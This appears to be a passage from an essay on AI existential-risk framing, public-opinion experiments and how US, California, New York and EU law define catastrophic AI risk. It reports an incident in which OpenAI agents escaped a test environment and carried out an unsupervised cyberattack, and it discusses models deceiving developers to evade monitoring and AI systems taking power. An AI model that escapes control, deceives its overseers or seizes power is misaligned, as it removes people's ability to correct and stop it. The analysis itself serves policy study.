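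Price suggests using the risk of commercial flights, which he estimates at one serious accident in ten million, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. He argues that anyone who wants to set the danger aside would have to be extremely confident that it isn't real, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to justify that confidence.

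One objection to Price is that his rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always describe a terrible enough disaster. He replies that we should rely on experts to filter out fanciful warnings, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good reason to study the danger, but we can't use it to decide how much money to spend on it or which proposed remedy to choose. A remedy can also have terrible consequences of its own.

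Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that concern about doomsday is no reason to stop talking about present harms, and the Center for AI Safety called for action on present harms in its press release. Agreeing that both matter doesn't show that both will get attention, but researchers can test whether they do.

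### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from February, May and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

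Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact. Reading headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

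| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, that fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the only significant change was the rise of 0.18. The fall also did not recur in the third study. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

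The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

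There is less evidence about institutions. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. It supports that shift but urges them to keep learning about the danger. So the statement reached governments but did not permanently set their agenda. Nobody has shown how much work on present harms went undone in the meantime.

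Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, which includes existential risk, and 2,959 as purely about ethics, which includes present harms. Safety research has therefore not crowded ethics research out of these conferences, although the totals can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without it.

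Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between camps. The split may be less complete than this sounds, because they sorted authors by keywords, and 51 per cent of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

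Other critics object to the ideas behind the warning. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the usual definitions of existential risk rest on what they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (roughly, the view that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most). They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

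Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they think it is dangerous to let a small, powerful group decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. They also warn of "response risk", the possibility that measures against existential risk do more harm than good.

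Their solution is to study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the question of what would make them bad. The 2023 statement partly does this, since people can agree on what extinction is without sharing a view of the ideal future. People also don't need to be longtermists to oppose extinction, because killing eight billion people would be terrible even if no one else were ever going to be born. But whether a permanent dictatorship counts as a disaster, or a future in which people live comfortably but lose their influence, depends on values, so a field that set values aside would have trouble deciding whether to study either one.

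In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods object that Bostrom sets too high a threshold for existential catastrophe. His 2002 grid classes genocide as a local disaster, and he wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods find this callous and argue that people who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the world for good, which is a permanent loss of human potential. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now dread, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

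A defender of Bostrom can reply that having a separate word for the loss of everyone doesn't make the loss of one people unimportant, and he did say that such events are terminal for their victims. But the word "existential" is open to the complaint because genocide threatens a people's existence in the ordinary sense. "Human extinction" avoids this problem, since nobody would take it to deny this.

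### Unstated assumptions about machines

In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind academic warnings about AI. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and work that did not fit the review. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Much of the literature treats AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable part of it defines dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness. One paper, for example, assumes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss the infrastructure AI needs, the power of large technology companies, or politics. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to how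 AI is built into society now.

The review is a useful warning about those 81 papers, but a weaker objection to the case for existential risk as a whole, because it leaves out books and reports that were not peer-reviewed, where several of the most influential arguments first appeared. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, depends on systems being able to plan and understand the effects of having power, but not on their being conscious. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be argued more carefully, but the strongest version of an argument is sometimes published outside journals.

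The philosopher Shannon Vallor sees the danger in people, who may surrender their own judgement to machines. This is a claim about the cause of harm, and it is compatible with several outcomes, including extinction. People who stopped trusting their own judgement might hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, as in gradual disempowerment, or fail to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong goal. A warning about extinction alone can miss that losing the habit of judging for ourselves might be a serious loss even if everyone survived.

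### Where the two sides part

More evidence would do little to settle the dispute if it were mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined whether it is, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

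The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared and how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
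| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

These results suggest that research could narrow the dispute, at least among people like Fridman's guests. They don't address Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who takes part in the discussion. Guests on one podcast don't represent humanity as a whole, and people who reject the framing may never state a view on existential risk that a language model could pair with another view. Koçak and colleagues did try to recover values that speakers left unstated, and two human reviewers had no reservations about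 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

### How wording changes the answer

Wording can also affect how likely people say a catastrophe is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent. It was 10 per cent among other respondents, who were asked specifically about humans' inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome.

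Taken literally, the second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome. Naming a cause may have raised the second answer by making the outcome easier to imagine. The difference may also look larger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can then move a median from 5 to 10. A headline that quotes either figure should include the question.

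In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 respondents, they recommend that campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

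Hoes and Gilardi found that immediate harms worry people more than extinction does. But a campaign about jobs may win support for retraining schemes and do nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic. Someone who wants action on extinction risk has to mention it at some point, or the public may support measures that don't reduce it.

### Which word to use

Later appeals have moved away from naming a single outcome. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the appeal specifies a technology and a policy, people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction can both sign it. It does not cover harm from less advanced systems, such as a model that helps terrorists make a virus. *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, focuses on speed. People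 who reject a ban may accept a slower pace, but they can agree to slow down without agreeing on how much.

The main alternatives to "existential risk" as a term for the danger itself are "extinction", "takeover" and "catastrophe". The table applies them to some of the futures discussed so far, using "takeover" to mean that AI systems seize power.

| Future | Extinction | Takeover | Catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
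|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | yes | yes | yes | on most definitions |
| AI systems seize power and people live well | no | yes | disputed | disputed |
| A dictator with obedient AI rules almost unopposed for ever | no | no | yes | on most definitions |
| A pandemic kills 60 million people and humanity recovers | no | no | yes | no |
| People gradually lose their influence but stay comfortable | no | no | disputed | disputed |

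"Extinction" is the clearest of these words, and the right one for anyone who means that everybody would die. Using it for the other futures, such as a dictatorship, would mislead people.

"Takeover" names something people can watch for, since AI systems might visibly gain power long before anyone died. But it describes only one route to disaster, and so leaves out misuse of AI by terrorists and dictators. "Catastrophe" covers nearly everything people fear, but it applies equally to disasters that humanity would recover from within decades and disasters that it would never recover from.

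"Existential risk" was meant to make that distinction, and philosophers still need a term for it. The term works less well in public, where many people hear "existential" as another word for extinction and others use it for any threat to a company or a country. Few would guess that it might include a peaceful world that stopped developing new technology. A speaker can usually avoid the confusion by naming the outcome and, where it matters, the cause, as in "AI systems could take power from us permanently" or "terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic that kills most people". Listeners can then tell what would count as evidence against the claim.

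## How laws define catastrophic AI risk

Legislators have to define a danger precisely enough for officials and courts to recognise it, so unlike Ord, they can't leave open how much humanity would have to lose. Their definitions vary widely. In one American law, "existential risk" means human extinction, while under California law a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people.

### Extinction in federal law

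The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 added the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the U.S. Code. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under these definitions, a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse would normally count only as a global catastrophic risk, although Bostrom and Ord would call either one existential.

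A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) defined existential risk as "the risk of human extinction". The final wording may be slightly broader, because an outcome can result in extinction without being extinction. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over and lasts until a supervolcano causes human extinction. Someone could argue that the takeover was already an outcome that results in extinction.

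The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or do significant harm to civilisation, so something can be an "existential threat" under the Act without posing an existential risk. An earlier U.S. Senate bill included threats that could "lead to human extinction", but the final definition doesn't mention extinction. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war and the intentional or accidental dangers of emerging technologies, which would cover AI.

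These oddities have few consequences, because the Act tells officials what to study and places no duties on AI companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years. The department has published the first one, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*.

### California's law, taken apart

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, regulates companies that develop "frontier models", meaning general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

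AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

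- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

| Part of the chain | What the definition requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | a material contribution from a developer's frontier model, through one of the three behaviours | that anyone meant to do harm, or that AI was the main cause |
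| Mechanism | a single incident from which the harm arises | any particular way for the harm to spread |
| Outcome | more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost | global scale, or harm that is permanent for humanity |

"Materially contribute" fits Mackie's account of causes, since the model only has to be one of the conditions that together produced the harm. The three behaviours describe only what the model does, so if it helps to make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether a terrorist or another AI system started the project.

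The behaviours still leave gaps in the definition. Read literally, it covers a cyberattack on a power grid if a hacker gives an AI agent the target and leaves it to work unsupervised, but not if the hacker uses a model and supervises every step, because the attack then has human oversight.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the law's exceptions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count either if the model made no material contribution to the harm.

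AI agents can engage in the behaviours these laws describe without causing the outcome they require, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained environment and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the damage was far below the thresholds. SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". One kind requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception. That exception may not help OpenAI, because it was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive it. But it is debatable whether escaping from the test environment involved "deceptive techniques".

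### New York's version

New York's definition is almost identical to the one in California's SB 53 as a result of political negotiations. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the state's bill with a nearly exact copy of SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

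The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the single incident and the three behaviours. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know or reasonably believe that one has happened, whereas California gives them 15 days. It also excludes falls in share value from property damage. If frontier models caused a flash crash like the one in 2010, which wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market, that loss would not count towards the $1 billion.

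### The European Union's systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it can cover much smaller harms as well as human extinction.

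The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this into instructions for companies. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that follow that chapter must always assess four risks:

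- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in the broad sense quoted earlier;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The research centre CSET stresses that companies are also expected to identify other systemic risks. The code gives examples to consider, including risks to democratic processes and economic security, and risks from the concentration of power.

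It also separates cause from mechanism more clearly than the American laws do. A "systemic risk source" is a factor that might create a risk, alone or with other factors. These sources include a model's ability to hack, a tendency to seek power, and weak human supervision. Companies must then model the "pathways" by which the risk could materialise. After a serious incident, they must describe the chain of events and analyse its root cause. Investigators needed this kind of information about the Hugging Face break-in.

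### Three situations

The table applies the definitions to a pandemic, a takeover by AI systems and a gradual loss of human influence. Its entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court or regulator might disagree with them.

| Situation | US Act of 2022 | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists start a pandemic with AI's help | global catastrophic risk; existential if everyone could die | yes, if the model gives expert-level help | yes |
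| AI systems take power | existential if everyone could die; otherwise probably global catastrophic | yes, if one incident could pass a threshold | yes, as loss of control |
| People slowly lose their influence | doubtful | no | only if a company identifies it as a further risk |

All the texts cover the terrorists' pandemic, but some might not cover an accidental leak of the same virus. If scientists used AI to design viruses for vaccine research and one leaked, their model would not have helped to create a weapon. If the model had also stayed under control, California's definition would not cover the resulting pandemic, even if it killed millions. The exception in the state laws could also apply if the leak came from lawful federal research. The European code covers accidents as well as attacks.

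Even when terrorists use a model, whether the law applies depends largely on what counts as expert-level help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave beginners at most modest help with laboratory work. A company might argue that its model only repeated what anyone could find online. That argument would be weaker if the model had corrected a user's mistakes step by step, because no public source offers that advice in the same form.

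A violent takeover would easily meet the state definitions, but a peaceful one might not. Suppose AI systems evaded their developers' control and gradually took over the government, but nobody was hurt and people kept their homes and savings. This would be an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's sixth premise, but it would meet neither threshold. The European code would cover it, since people could no longer direct or shut down the models. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI is harder to cover under any of these laws. His models wouldn't have escaped anyone's control, and if he ran the American federal government, he might make his conduct lawful. The closest match is concentration of power, which the European code lists as an example of a risk companies must consider, but not among the four they must always assess.

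Gradual disempowerment, in which competition leads people to hand over their work and decisions to AI, may involve no deaths, lost property or disobedient models. The European code covers part of this process under harmful manipulation, and a company could identify the rest as a risk to society. But each company assesses its own models, and it could truthfully report that withdrawing one would change very little because customers would switch to a competitor's. Every company could report this without any of them describing the danger.

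### What a single-incident rule leaves out

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of California's SB 53 that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" with more than 100 casualties. The final law has a lower casualty threshold, so it covers smaller disasters, but the harm must come from a single incident.

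Suppose a criminal gang sets unsupervised AI agents to attack 400 hospitals over two years. Each attack does $5 million of damage and leads to one death. The total of $2 billion and 400 deaths is well above both thresholds, but if each attack is a separate incident, each falls far below them. Under the earlier wording, the whole campaign could have counted as one course of conduct. But even that wording would probably not have covered the total if 400 unconnected gangs had each attacked one hospital.

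Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario has the same structure on a larger scale. The attack on the power grids could count as a single incident if the attackers left it to AI systems, but the fifteen years of propaganda, surveillance and job losses that made the attack so destructive would not. A company that examined only the final attack might conclude that the remedy was better security for power stations, which would leave society as fragile as before.

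Some kind of single-incident rule makes sense because, without one, almost any fault in a widely used product could eventually pass the threshold. If a popular shopping agent wrongly took $20 from each of 60 million people, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, but most people would call that a scandal rather than a catastrophe and expect refunds. The earlier wording was a compromise that would have added up harms from one scheme but left out unconnected ones.

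### Why count deaths and dollars?

Legislators may have chosen these thresholds because they are simple and outsiders can verify them. The findings at the start of SB 53 don't explain the choice, but the law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider both qualities when it advises each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. A court could count deaths and add up repair costs far more easily than it could decide whether humanity had lost most of its potential, which depends on what makes a future good.

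The penalties make the definition of "catastrophic" more important. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks the Act's rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. If "catastrophic" meant a great loss of expected value, a company accused of misleading the public could reply that it valued the future differently.

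California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes as covering mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One commenter on the guide worried that courts could stretch the bill's phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" much further than its supporters intended. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such phrase.

Responsibility for a harm has to be established separately from its size. New York's Act lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be to blame, so a developer whose model helped a terrorist would presumably blame the terrorist. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. It penalizes developers for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following their own safety plans, which are much easier to prove than responsibility for a disaster.

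A low threshold also lets officials act early. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times as high as California's. Nobody could enforce a law against extinction once it had happened, and a secretly permanent dictatorship might never be discovered. But an accident that injured 51 people would leave most institutions intact and able to investigate it.

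### Harm that humanity can recover from

None of these texts requires a catastrophe to be irreversible. The federal definition of a global catastrophic risk includes events that only "set back" civilisation. A chemical attack that injured 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's law even if they all recovered within a month. The European code treats harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, alongside speed and the tendency to set off other harms. Companies consider it when they look for risks, but a risk can be systemic without it. Irreversibility matters a little more in the code's reporting deadlines. Companies normally have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten to report a death.

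This is sensible for laws meant to prevent disasters, but a death threshold alone doesn't distinguish an accident from human extinction. A company that wanted only to meet the legal definition could focus on whatever was most likely to kill 51 people. As with the four pandemics, the most likely cause of a disaster may not be the most likely cause of extinction. SB 53 lets companies set several tiers of danger in their plans, so they can address extinction separately, but it doesn't require them to.

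Critics point to other omissions in the definitions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts of the European code listed infringements of fundamental rights among the identified systemic risks. The final code only requires companies to consider such infringements when looking for further risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 leaves out contractors, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents. These people may be well placed to notice a slow harm that no one is assigned to watch for.

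Legislators could widen the definitions once they understand slow harms better. California's yearly review concerns which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a catastrophe. Starting in 2028, the office that administers New York's Act can recommend changes to any part of it in annual reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter ask for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. The European chapter also endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment, which gives companies a reason to consider gradual disempowerment before anyone can measure it.
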